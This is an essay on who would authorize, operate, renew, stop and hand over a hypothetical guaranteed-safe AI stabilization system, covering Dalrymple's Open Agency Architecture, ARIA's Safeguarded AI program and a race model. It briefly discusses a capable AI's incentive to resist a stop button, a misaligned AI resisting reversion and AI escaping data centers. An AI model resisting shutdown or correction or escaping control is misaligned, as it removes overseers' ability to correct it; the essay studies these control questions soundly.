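# Who would authorize and operate a guaranteed-safe AI stabilization system

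## What the system would do and which decisions someone must make

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems that come with a checkable argument that they will stay within stated limits. Engineers make the same kind of argument for bridges and reactors when they show that, for given loads and materials, the chance of failure is below a certain number. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because they think testing alone cannot give that kind of confidence. They note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, yet users got past its safeguards within a day. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. After engineers developed a deeper theory of structures, the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade.

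Some researchers would use a guaranteed-safe AI as a stabilization system, running it at world scale to keep dangerous AI from causing a catastrophe until people find a more lasting answer. No such system exists, and nobody has demonstrated that one is possible. If one were built, someone would have to approve it, run it and be able to stop it. Researchers have written far more about proving such a system safe than about who would do these things.

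### The three parts, on a power grid

A power grid is a manageable example, and *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a research program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists grid balancing among the possible early demonstrations. A hypothetical AI controller would decide every five minutes how much each power station generates and, when supply runs short, which districts lose power.

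The safety argument starts from a world model, a mathematical description of how the controller's choices interact with everything relevant, including the lines, the weather, and the demand for heat. The model does not have to describe the whole world, but it must handle two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can assign probabilities to tomorrow's wind, but they cannot sensibly do the same for a saboteur's actions. The model therefore includes a set of possible saboteur behaviors, and the safety claim has to hold for every one of them.

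The next part is the safety specification, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. For the grid, it might require that the chance of any hospital losing power during the coming week stay below one in 10,000. An example in Dalrymple's plan caps the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

The verifier checks the controller against the specification, inside the world model, and produces a proof certificate or at least an upper bound on the probability of failure. A powerful AI that nobody trusts can find the proof, because a far simpler program can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of such a checker at a few hundred lines of code.

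All of this holds inside the model, and the same authors offer a simple calculation of how much carries over to the real world. Suppose the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, for n steps. A controller with a proof of safety in the model then stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With a decision every five minutes, a week contains 2,016 steps and a year 105,120. If ε is one in 100,000, the floor for the same controller is about 98 percent over a week and about 35 percent over a year. A shorter horizon gives a stronger guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But unless people use these reviews to find and correct the model's errors, 52 weekly renewals at 98 percent multiply out to the same 35 percent.

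### The acute risk period

The case for running such a system on the whole world rests on the idea of an acute risk period, the time during which a badly built or misused AI could cause a global catastrophe because no adequate defense exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, put this idea at the center of its strategy (MIRI 2017). MIRI argued that nobody can yet describe a good long-run future with much confidence, so humanity needs a stable period in which to work it out. That period cannot begin until the acute risk has ended, since people who make irreversible decisions under severe time pressure will probably make terrible ones. MIRI thought the most likely way to develop the technology needed to end the risk was to use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most cognitive work. This AGI would have only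 the minimum abilities needed for the task.

MIRI (2024) has since turned toward government policy, though it still saw some chance of a "megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period." In Dalrymple's ARIA plan, defense against future rogue AIs is an eventual application of verified systems. Dalrymple's earlier design, the Open Agency Architecture, aimed directly at that defense.

Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, use the term "pivotal act" for an action that would resolve the danger from AI or greatly improve the odds of avoiding it. They deliberately keep the term narrow to exclude work that is merely useful. A common example is a machine that melts the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI systems run. People who use this example mean to show how much power a pivotal act would require, and do not propose it as a plan.

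Dalrymple and colleagues describe some smaller applications that suggest what a stabilization system would do from day to day. They imagine AI that rewrites old software so that attackers find no bugs in it, AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA and refuses those that could help make a pathogen, and AI that manages data centers and keeps unauthorized programs off the computers. They describe these as separate products, and a hospital could adopt the safer software by choice. But a system that policed data centers everywhere would have to work against owners who want to train a forbidden model and have not agreed to be policed.

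All of this is still at the stage of research plans and early tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a conference with participants from 11 countries, concluded that the science of trustworthy AI does not yet cover all the risks. Even the grid example is beyond current methods. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the ARIA plan, Ammann warns that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and proposes instead certificates that an AI learns to produce and a small trusted program can check. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) had already redirected the program toward general verification tools. The leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which is far smaller in scope than a system meant to work worldwide.

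### Why a proof does not settle who may deploy

Suppose the grid crosses a border. One specification protects the northern country's hospitals and lets the controller cut off southern factories in a shortage, while another reverses those priorities. A competent team might prove a controller safe under either specification. Both proofs would be correct, but the owner of a southern factory could not learn from them why the north got to choose.

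Song and colleagues define verification as asking "did I build the system right?" and validation as asking "did I build the right system?" A proof certificate provides verification. Validation depends on the needs of users, developers and society, which may conflict, and a proof cannot determine whose needs should count.

Dalrymple and colleagues define the specification as encoding society's criteria for acceptable risk, which should ideally come from collective deliberation. They do not say who would deliberate or what would happen if those people could not agree, and they state that their concern is mainly technical. Ammann treats the legitimacy of specifications as an open research problem and adds that a proof is valuable only to the extent that other parties will act on it.

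The proof does help politically. Outsiders can read a written specification and object to it, which is hard to do with a system trained and tested in secret. Rivals who distrust each other can also check the same certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, some of which could be ratified only because each state could verify what the others were doing. A government that suspects the operator of lying can confirm what the machine will do, at least within the model, but this gives the government no say over whether the machine should do it.

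Defenders of pivotal acts sometimes argue that if the alternative is that everyone dies, it matters little who acts, because everyone gains about equally from survival. That seems right about the rescue itself, but much less right about the years after it. Whoever controls the only system able to police the world's computers will be tempted to use it for purposes unrelated to dangerous AI. A narrow specification could rule those uses out, but then a great deal depends on who writes the specification and who can change it.

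### Six decisions

Controlling the system involves at least six decisions. Different bodies could make them, as one possible arrangement for the cross-border grid shows.

| Decision | What someone must settle | Possible holder for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the specification | Which harms count, and how much risk of each is acceptable | Both parliaments |
| Authorize launch | Whether the proof and the world model are good enough to switch the system on | A joint safety regulator |
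| Operate | How to run the machine, secure it and respond to alarms | A grid company |
| Renew | Whether to allow another term when the current one expires | The regulator, with the consent of both energy ministers |
| Stop | When to end operation early, and which backup takes over | The duty officer in either country's control room |
| Hand over | Who receives the model, the computers and the authority next | The two governments, by treaty |

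Approving a specification and authorizing a launch can happen years apart. A parliament might decide how much risk to hospitals is acceptable long before any controller can meet that standard, while the decision to launch depends on evidence about a particular controller. Dalrymple's plan would have diverse groups of stakeholders deliberate over acceptable risks and then make a go/no-go decision about each new deployment.

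The authorizer is the body that must approve the system before it may launch or continue. The operator holds the model and the computers and runs them from day to day. Other dangerous industries already separate these roles. The developer of a safety-critical system must state the assumptions behind its safety case, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, and a regulator can challenge them. With AI, the separation is only as effective as the authorizer's control over the computers. An operator with a copy of the model and enough computers could try to run it without the verifier, and a certificate alone can't prevent that.

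A system authorized for a fixed term ends at expiry unless someone renews it, but stopping it earlier requires someone to act. Stopping can also be dangerous. Nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can bring any such system to a safe state. It is not obvious what the safe state would be for a stabilization system. If the system is what holds dangerous AI back, turning it off may restart the acute risk period. But if nobody dares turn it off, the authorizer has no practical power to stop it.

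Someone may also make part of the decision to stop the system well before any emergency. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system as it runs and disabling it on signs that its world model has gone wrong. Whoever sets the threshold decides in advance how far observations can depart from the model's predictions before the system is disabled. A low threshold may let an attacker shut down the world's defenses by feeding the sensors odd data, while a high one leaves the system acting on a model that no longer fits the world.

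The early strategy left the decision about handing over control most open. MIRI wanted the project that builds the AI to have "trustworthy command", a commitment to the common good, strong security, and a lead over its competitors. In 2017, it believed that no existing project met all its conditions. It set no length for the stable period, during which trustworthy commanders may retire, companies may change owners, and governments may lose elections.

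### Three tests for a candidate

Each candidate for these roles faces the same three tests. The first is accountability, the duty to answer to others who can obtain information, judge the conduct and impose a consequence. All three powers are necessary. A company that publishes monthly safety reports is open but not accountable if its readers cannot fine it, dismiss its directors or shut off its computers. The power to punish also does not help an authorizer who depends on the operator for every fact about what the system did.

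A veto lets one party block a decision by withholding consent, and its effect depends on the decision it covers. A state with a veto over launch can keep the system from starting. A state with a veto over renewal can end a system that everyone else has come to rely on. A state with a veto over stopping could keep the system running against the wishes of all the others.

Succession rules determine who takes over when an authorizer or operator leaves, fails, changes owners or reaches the end of its mandate. They must work even if the operator goes bankrupt while the system is running. Someone must already have named a successor with the staff and machines to continue without a gap, and someone must have the power to compel the transfer if the old operator's creditors or its government object.

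A candidate can do well on one test at the expense of another. Each additional veto lets one more party hold the operator accountable, but that party can also block a launch or an orderly handover while the acute risk continues.

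## The founding coalition in the Open Agency Architecture

In December 2022, Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, posted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft design for a stabilization system. He wanted an AI that would help people end the acute risk period ethically, without introducing catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. He meant the system as a stopgap and accepted, in a comment under the post, that humanity would later need something more ambitious.

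In March 2024 davidad added a note to the 2022 draft saying that his plan for ARIA had made it largely outdated, and his view of the danger has changed since. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (2026), a dialogue with an interviewer who uses the name Vals, he judged that AI development on its default path would probably lead to systems able to end the acute risk period acceptably. He still called the remaining risk of 5 to 8 percent unacceptable. The draft is still useful because it contains a procedure for deciding whether to launch.

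Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie explained the design in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) after discussions with davidad, who proofread the text. They trace its name to Eric Drexler, whose *The Open Agency Model* contrasts a single AI agent with hidden goals and plans with an "open agency" in which some AI systems propose plans, others criticize them and others carry out limited tasks. Drexler cautioned that the model describes roles and that one large AI could fill all of them, and by the same reasoning one company could own all the systems.

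### From an agenda to a vote

If a coalition were worried about engineered pandemics, an agenda-setting system in davidad's procedure would first help "human representatives" agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. According to Kolly and Segerie, the agenda would also cover the means, such as nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot. People might accept one and loathe the other, so whoever controls the agenda already has a good deal of power.

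AI services that davidad calls elicitors would then help people write down what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some elicitors would look for problems by generating futures that satisfy every written wish but that people would still hate. A system like the ones programmers use to track changes in code would record which stakeholders had reviewed each piece, where some had deferred to others, and where they had agreed to disagree.

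He expected the resulting specification to be narrow. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, much of which he wrote, he proposed building it from boundaries that the AI must not cross, such as the one around a person's body. The system could then protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. A narrow specification gives the parties less to disagree about, though they would still have to agree on how the system ends the acute risk period.

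Next, the planner would train candidate policies, which are rules an AI uses to choose its actions. A bargaining solver would calculate what each stakeholder gains from each policy and select one that nobody could improve for one stakeholder without making it worse for another.

The decision to launch comes next. A review process would give stakeholders reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. They would then decide whether the policy is ready by "weighted majority vote, or something that a weighted majority prefers to majority vote," as davidad put it. The second option lets the coalition replace its voting rule, but someone must set the weights first. A member with 51 percent of the weight could approve a launch alone and also choose the rule for later launches. If three members each had a third, any two could do both together.

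The people who prepare the reports can sway the decision almost as much as the people who vote, because nearly any policy looks attractive compared with a forecast of imminent disaster. davidad does not discuss who would staff the review.

Kolly and Segerie's account doesn't include the vote. The solver makes the final decision, and engineers then examine the chosen policy by looking inside the neural network and trying to make it fail. Leaving out the vote may only be a simplification, but it would greatly change the stakeholders' role. A majority of them could use a vote to reject the solver's proposal, which makes them the authorizer. Without a vote, they have agreed in advance to accept a computed result, and they can influence it only through the wishes and weights that go into the calculation.

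### Whose majority

Five days before he posted the design, davidad published *AI Neorealism* (2022), which sets a test for any AI strategy. The strategy should be a strong Pareto improvement for "an implementation-adequate coalition (approximately, a weighted majority)" of strategically relevant AI decision-makers, meaning that every member of the coalition does better under it than under the alternatives. Each member judges this by its own preferences, with as much information as it could realistically have. Davidad was optimistic that negotiators could get a strategy adopted if it passed this test, and he thought that one that failed would require unrealistic victories in governance.

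This majority is defined by power, since a coalition is adequate if its members can together put the plan into effect. Those members are presumably the companies and governments that control the leading AI projects and the chips. The stakeholders who vote in the review may be quite different, and davidad does not explain how the two groups relate. The test also covers only gains to coalition members, so a handful of governments and companies could pass it by all benefiting, even if a country with no AI industry were left worse off.

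He set a wider moral standard in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), arguing that proposals should come as close as possible to fair improvements for all citizens. He also argued that governments would have to negotiate the system's objectives internationally, without creating a world government. He proposed to start the bargaining from a "random dictator" baseline, in which chance decides whose preferences count. A commenter objected that a few fanatics who want heretics tortured could then dominate the talks, since everyone else would concede almost anything to avoid the risk of a fanatic being chosen.

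davidad replied that the random dictator would choose only among changes that leave nobody worse off than in a world without superintelligence, which rules out torture. I.e., the baseline protects people whatever their weight. But the commenter had a further worry, which this reply does not remove. A fanatic may regard any relief of a heretic's pain as making the world worse. If the solver counts that as a loss to the fanatic, then the rule that nobody may lose gives the fanatic a veto over helping the heretic. Somebody has to decide which losses count, and that is a political decision even if it ends up as a line in the solver's code.

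### Decades or a week

The phrase "founding coalition" appears once in the 2022 draft, where davidad suggests that its members could let the top-level policy run for "some number of decades." They would weigh the harm of locking in certain arrangements for that long against the time researchers need to find a more ambitious solution to alignment.

Kolly and Segerie give the same policy an example time frame of a week, and the narrow AI agents working under it a minute. If people disliked the result after the week, they could start over. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad was optimistic about finding specifications that keep people safe for a few weeks, but they thought that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

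Both figures are only illustrations, but they imply very different kinds of consent. With a 20-year term, a child born on launch day would be an adult before the coalition had to decide again, and few of the officials who cast the first vote would still be in office. Weekly terms would expire more than 1,000 times over the same period. No group of governments could reopen negotiations every week, so in practice renewal would be automatic or handled by a small standing committee. Short terms also give more power to anyone whose consent is needed for renewal.

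This design uses an expiry date instead of a stop button. Engineers would train the AI with rewards that turn negative after a deadline unless it has shut down in an orderly way. In his 2023 list, davidad presents this as a way around the known problem that a capable AI has reasons to prevent people from pressing a stop button. The timer lets stakeholders change course periodically, as long as the specification has kept most of them physically and mentally intact.

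Between expiry dates, people could also revert the top-level policy by deleting it and repeating the modeling, planning and checking. Kolly and Segerie describe this as a remedy for bugs rather than for misalignment, presumably because a misaligned AI might resist. They do not discuss who could order a reversion or what would protect the world in the meantime.

According to a footnote in davidad's 2022 draft, the AI would be building "planetary-scale infrastructure" for an initial period after launch. Deleting the policy would not remove this infrastructure, so it could outlast the coalition's mandate. The draft contains no rule about who would own it.

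It is also unclear what would come next. One reader who later reviewed Kolly and Segerie's post thought the system would be permanent because, as the reader understood it, the system could not safely automate AI safety research. If it cannot, people would have to find its successor largely without its help before the term ran out.

### Why Apollo and not Manhattan

davidad describes what the system would do as a "pivotal process". The term comes from Andrew Critch, who argued in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* for changing humanity's course through many acts by many people and institutions instead of one decisive act. Critch accepted that this costs more in coordination, but he thought it might be more practicable and involve less extreme risks.

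In the 2023 annex, davidad guessed that a program with many contributing companies and countries, like Apollo or the International Space Station, would suit his architecture more naturally than an approach that depends on tuning a single artifact. This was because his architecture has many separate parts, and the techniques he thought useful for them were spread across the strengths of different AI companies. He guessed that a project to tune a single artifact would tend to look like the Manhattan Project.

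This is a reasonable guess about who would build the system, but it leaves largely open who would run it. His two models, Apollo and the space station, differ on this point. NASA, an agency of one government, directed Apollo and hired contractors, while the space station belongs to several governments that each supplied parts of it and kept authority over them. Keeping control of a share of a trained neural network seems much harder than keeping control of a laboratory module, because anyone with a copy could run the whole network.

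In a comment on the 2023 post, Kolly wrote that the formal models probably should not be public, and that guarding them against theft would make it harder to coordinate internationally and to bring in many researchers. A proof of safety would also mean little to an outside government that could not inspect the world model behind it.

davidad thought powerful actors would rather join such a coalition than race each other, provided that they had a good story about how the coalition would govern the result. He acknowledged that this works only if they believe that even the winner of a race faces a real chance of existential catastrophe. He was more optimistic than some that many of them already believed it.

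The annex also contains a roadmap for the fastest case, with early research and then projects inside AI companies filling the second half of 2023. In the next stage, which davidad called critical, the companies would formally and collectively agree to invest more in the architecture. He hoped for this in late 2024 or 2025 and set 2028 as the latest date. An international consortium to build the system would follow by 2029, which he hoped was early enough that people who favor rapid progress would not feel it as a slowdown.

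The companies thus come before the consortium, and the roadmap calls for a worked-out bargaining mechanism at the companies' stage, so governments that joined later might find the rules already written. Planning for the consortium was to begin in 2024, so governments could have been consulted earlier, but the roadmap gives them no formal role before the final stage.

Each leading company could also block the project in practice, whatever the voting rules were, by continuing to develop larger models. Kolly and Segerie estimated that the major companies would have to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and warned that the plan could fail quickly if even some refused.

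Segerie reviewed the post about two years later and found international coordination "an even bigger bottleneck than I thought." He still counted the stage of company commitments as nearly complete, because ARIA had funded davidad's work and prominent researchers had backed it in a joint manifesto. That seems generous, since a government grant and researchers' signatures do not commit any AI company to anything.

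### What the two accounts leave blank

The two accounts cover the earliest of the six decisions that someone must make about a stabilization system in detail, but contain almost nothing about the decisions that come after launch.

| Decision | davidad, December 2022 | Kolly and Segerie, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the specification | Human representatives, with AI assistance | Stakeholders, through a political bargain |
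| Authorize launch | A weighted majority of stakeholders, or a rule it prefers | The bargaining solver, followed by safety checks |
| Operate | No holder | No holder |
| Renew | A time bound of decades, which the founding coalition may set | A time limit of, for example, a week; no holder |
| Stop | No holder | Reversion to an earlier step; no holder |
| Hand over | No holder | No holder |

Kolly and Segerie object that the Open Agency Architecture substitutes a political bargain for a technical solution to the question of what the AI should aim for. Nobody has answered their questions about who the stakeholders would be, how each would be represented and weighted, and how to measure what each stands to gain or lose. Their candidates include countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies and people not yet born. They hope that most parties would put humanity's survival first and that testing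 would expose harmful demands, but they are unsure how robust the arrangement would be.

davidad made much the same point himself. Adopting the architecture is not enough, he wrote in the annex, without "saying something substantive about who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders." He suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives, and went no further.

The choice of weights could greatly change how much influence each country has. If votes followed population, India and China together would hold more than a third of them. If each of the 193 UN member states had one vote, those two would hold about 1 percent. If votes followed computing power, most countries would have very few votes. A government would want to know the weights before it joined, but the coalition cannot settle them until it has members. The first proposal would probably come from the countries whose participation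 is indispensable, those with the chips and the AI companies. So the initial weights would probably reflect power more than population.

The operator's position is even less clear. In his 2023 list, davidad wanted data centers that erase their contents when attackers break in, and strict control over physical access to the computers so that nobody could help a dangerous AI escape. Somebody would have to employ the guards and technicians these measures require. Stakeholders would receive reports and could vote on them, but they could not hold the operator accountable, because davidad gives them no way to dismiss an operator who lies in the reports or ignores the vote.

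Leaving out voting weights is understandable in an early draft about a technical idea that may prove impossible. davidad expected that if any of his main hypotheses were false, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe." But those hypotheses concern world models, specifications, verification and timers. Testing them would not reveal whether an operator would refuse to hand over the computers, so the coalition would find out only after launch.

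A commenter proposed trying out new forms of governance in simple simulated worlds, and davidad agreed. He imagined forecasters predicting each action's outcomes, while a broader group of stakeholders said how much they valued each outcome. Two years after the 2023 post, Segerie regretted that nobody had built even a video-game version of the system. This lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending such research programs to policymakers.

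## A national research agency: ARIA and its Safeguarded AI program

Dalrymple got public funding for part of his design from ARIA, which made him director of its Safeguarded AI program and says it has backed the program with £59 million. The agency funds research and has claimed no role in running an AI at world scale. The program's promised result was a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as planning clinical trials. Dalrymple said that research at Britain's AI Safety Institute directly informs policy, while ARIA would do fundamental research that might open up new options for governance in three to ten years.

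ARIA is still a useful test case because a government looking for a public body to authorize or run a stabilization system might well start with a similar agency, and because Dalrymple had to decide who would control the most dangerous part of the research.

The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* allows ARIA to carry out research, exploit scientific knowledge, form companies and enter joint ventures. These powers probably allow it to run its own experimental AI. They do not allow it to inspect a data center, license a developer or order anyone to turn off a computer. ARIA would need a new law to police AI in Britain and the agreement of other governments to do so elsewhere.

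The Act also allows ARIA to favor research with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure. This tolerance for failure suits a funder of speculative science, whose failed projects usually lose only money, but it would be worrying in the operator of a system that restrains dangerous AI.

### One institution with a diverse board

The program had three parts. One would produce public tools for writing world models and checking proofs, and another would apply them in particular industries. The third, on machine learning, would produce AI systems that provably meet whatever specification their developers write. Dalrymple saw a substantial risk in this, because the method would work equally well for a specification that ignored the people it affected. He expected success to make AI accidents less likely but misuse considerably easier.

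He therefore wanted a single institution in Britain to do all the machine-learning work in a secure environment. Staff would sign strict nondisclosure agreements, and the institution would guard its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained neural network) and even most of its concrete ideas for algorithms. A diverse board would decide what to publish or release. The institution's only mission would be to ensure that the expected benefits of AI to humanity substantially exceed the risks. It could partner with companies and government bodies only if doing so served that mission.

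ARIA set aside one £18 million grant for this institution and first offered to pay up to five small teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA (2025) demanded new standards of governance and security, citing the "global significance" of the capabilities and the harm that a careless host could do to outsiders. The host had to be a nonprofit, but ARIA invited existing organizations to create an affiliated nonprofit, so an AI company could presumably have applied.

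ARIA made its funding conditional on "highly robust governance mechanisms" but left applicants to design much of the governance themselves. In the *Call for proposals*, applicants also had to say whether they would mind sharing their ideas on governance structures with competitors, which suggests that ARIA hoped to learn from the applicants' ideas.

As a result, Dalrymple's plan has no rule about who would appoint the directors or who could dismiss them. A mission statement makes directors accountable only if someone outside the board can act when they ignore it. ARIA would have had some power over them as the funder, because the Act lets it attach conditions to a grant, including repayment, the return of property and the supply of information. The right to information could have been valuable, but the threat of having to repay £18 million would probably not deter the holder of an AI powerful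 enough to police the world's computers.

Dalrymple's plan gave the board authority over publication and release to outsiders. By 2025, according to a summary by fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, the board's mission extended to decisions about development and deployment. Under Dalrymple's plan, an operator could run a stabilization system on its own computers for years without needing the board's approval, because it would not have released anything.

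Dalrymple planned a second control, a process for groups of stakeholders to make go/no-go decisions. In an earlier version of the plan, he called this the "sociotechnical gate" and placed it within the machine-learning part of the program. He later moved it to the public part, where two to four teams of social scientists would develop it as open research. This made the process easier for outsiders to examine, but it also separated the people designing the gate from the institution that would hold the model. The plan does not specify whose decision would stand if the stakeholders voted against a launch but the board, which would have the computers, approved it.

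### When rivals would agree to wait

A careful institution in Britain would achieve little if rivals elsewhere built powerful AI without guarantees. Dalrymple used a simple game-theoretic model to work out when holding back would be in those rivals' interest.

In the model, two players each choose between racing ahead with mainstream AI and using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period ends. The outcome depends mainly on T, the number of years the guaranteed path takes, and *a*, the share of mainstream AI's economic value that players keep during those years. After T years they get the full value. Dalrymple discounts future income at 5.33 percent a year, the American federal funds rate when he wrote, so players on the guaranteed path keep this share of the total:

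V = *a*(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ, where γ = 1/1.0533

At the point Dalrymple labels as the reality after a successful program, T is 10 years and *a* is 16.9 percent. The players keep all of the value from after the tenth year, which is about 59 percent of the discounted total, and 16.9 percent of the other 41 percent, so V is about 66 percent.

Payoffs run from 0 for an accident to 1 for winning a race with an AI that turns out to be aligned. Dalrymple puts the chance of an accident at 50 percent for mainstream AI and 0.6 percent for guaranteed AI. A player who loses to an aligned mainstream AI gets a tenth of the winner's value. If only one player races, that player wins 95 percent of the time. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the average payoff without an accident is 0.55. The risk of an accident cuts this to about 0.28. The same reasoning gives the other payoffs:

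| | Rival uses guarantees | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player uses guarantees** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player races** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is using guarantees or racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate and may each settle for a hare instead. With Dalrymple's other numbers fixed, lower values of V produce two less hopeful games.

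| V | Game | What each player prefers | Dalrymple's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 28% | Deadlock | A race, even over an agreement that both would keep | Perception before the program: 30 years, 3% (V = 23%) |
| About 28% to 51% | Prisoner's dilemma | An agreement over a race, but best of all to race while the other holds back | None |
| Above about 51% | Stag hunt | To hold back if the other does, and otherwise to race | Perception after success: 13 years, 6% (V = 54%). Reality after success: 10 years, 16.9% (V = 66%) |

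The length of the guaranteed path matters far more than the share of value kept. If the path takes 30 years, raising that share from 3 to 20 percent only moves the players from deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma. Shortening the path to 13 years produces a stag hunt even if the share stays at 3 percent. Dalrymple hoped to persuade the world that the path could take less than 15 years and yield more than 5 percent of the value along the way.

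Even in a stag hunt, two players who expect each other to race will both race. With the payoffs above, holding back makes sense only if a player thinks the rival is at least 57 percent likely to hold back too. Coordination would presumably be harder with more players, since six independent rivals who are each 90 percent likely to hold back will all do so only 53 percent of the time.

The result also depends heavily on the 50 percent chance of an accident. Dalrymple chose that figure to express as little confidence as possible either way. At the point in his model that represents a successful program, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma if players put the chance of an accident below about 34 percent. More patient players, who discount the future at only 1 percent a year, would hold back if they put it above about 9 percent. His own 2026 estimate of the remaining risk on AI's default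 path, 5 to 8 percent, is below both thresholds. That estimate may not measure quite the same thing, but a government that used it in the model would find a reason to race.

The assumption that matters most for control of the system is that if a guaranteed system wins, the losing side gets at least 99 percent of what the winner gets. Dalrymple assumes this because his design would be multilateral, but nobody can promise it without knowing who will write the specification and who can change it later. If players expected the loser to get less than about half of the winner's benefits, each would do better to race whatever the other did, even at the point in the model that represents a successful program. The model therefore shows what rivals would do if they already trusted whoever ran the system, but it gives them no way to decide whom to trust.

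### What changed in 2025 and 2026

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In an interview that ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that AI companies now seemed likely to develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway, so a dedicated team was worth much less than when the program began. He had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. When he mentioned this to Ammann, then the program's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, the technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call.

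This was a good way to decide about a research grant, since waiting would have wasted money and the applicants' time, but it would be an alarming way to decide whether to launch or shut down a stabilization system. Yet the Act allows ARIA to set its own procedure and to delegate any of its functions to a single authorized member of staff, with no exception for unusually important decisions.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects in industry and moved most of its applied work to cybersecurity. ARIA said that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available." This is a serious problem for the original idea of a gatekeeper, a verified safeguard that keeps an AI within agreed limits, because someone who can download a dangerous model can run it without the gatekeeper.

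Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In the May 2026 version of the plan, Ammann judges that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA moved the £18 million into its open verification tools. Verified software doesn't require global authorization, but it cannot stop anyone from training a dangerous model, so it can do only part of what a stabilization system would do.

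The single institution and its board were dropped from the plan along with the machine-learning work. Ammann still wants diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate over acceptable risks, but her version no longer mentions a go/no-go decision. She asks which institutions could keep such technology accountable and open to challenge once it is in use, but leaves the answer to future research.

The program is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has not yet worked out who will maintain and govern the open tools after that. According to *ARIA*, a notice for applicants from Innovate UK Business Connect, the latest call for proposals opened on September 4, 2026, with a first cutoff of October 31. Teams will write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, while a separate team tries to break it. ARIA expects to fund only a few of these projects and may make no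 awards in a given round.

### What a minister can do

ARIA's governance is much better defined than that of the institution it meant to fund. In the 2022 Act, the UK Parliament gave most of the power to the Secretary of State, the government minister responsible for the agency.

| Power | Holder | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the chair and other non-executive members | The minister | Non-executives must be in the majority, and one seat always goes to the government's chief scientific adviser |
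| Remove a non-executive member | The minister | Almost none, though the chief scientific adviser is exempt |
| Appoint the chief executive and other executive members | The chair, after consulting the other non-executives | The minister may refuse consent on national-security grounds; a chief executive may serve two terms of up to five years |
| Remove an executive member from office | The minister | National security only |
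| Give ARIA binding directions | The minister | National security only |
| Dissolve ARIA | The minister, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament | Not before late February 2032 |

The minister chose the first chief executive, but the chair appoints later ones, and the minister cannot reject a candidate merely for disagreeing with the government. The minister has more power over the non-executive members, and may remove them for long absence, unfitness or any other reason the minister considers appropriate. After an election, a new minister could replace most of ARIA's members within weeks. Voters may reasonably want ministers to have that power over a research funder, but it would also let each new government put its own people in charge of a stabilization system if ARIA ran one.

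The minister can veto almost anything ARIA does by issuing a national-security direction. The minister need only consider the direction "necessary or expedient," and the Act does not require it to be published. The minister can forbid ARIA to launch a system and can presumably also order it to keep one running, as long as operating the system falls within ARIA's functions. These directions would not have bound the planned nonprofit, but ARIA could have passed them on through its grant conditions. The nonprofit's board might then have had to choose between its duty to humanity and its funding.

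ARIA is clearly accountable to the minister, who can demand information, judge what it shows and remove the people responsible. ARIA must provide this information even if it has promised someone confidentiality, except where data protection or legal privilege applies. The minister can also stop its grants, because the Act permits but does not require the government to fund ARIA.

Parliament and the public learn much less. Parliament receives an annual report and accounts that the state auditor has examined, and the parliamentary ombudsman can investigate complaints of bad administration by the agency. But Parliament did not require ARIA to answer freedom-of-information requests. A journalist who wanted to read a system's safety case would depend on what ARIA chose to publish or what the minister's department released.

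This arrangement works best when the minister and the agency disagree, because the minister then has both a reason to investigate and the power to punish. It works badly if they agree on something improper, such as adding a clause to the specification that protects British companies from foreign competitors. The minister would know about the clause and approve of it, and the auditor would find no problem because the accounts would balance.

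The rules for closing ARIA are a useful model for succession. The minister must consult the agency before dissolving it, and both Houses must approve the draft regulations. These can transfer ARIA's property, rights and liabilities to the minister or anyone else, including property that ARIA could not otherwise transfer. They can also let contracts and court cases continue. A company's creditors could not easily block such a transfer, and the law would make clear who owned the computers afterward.

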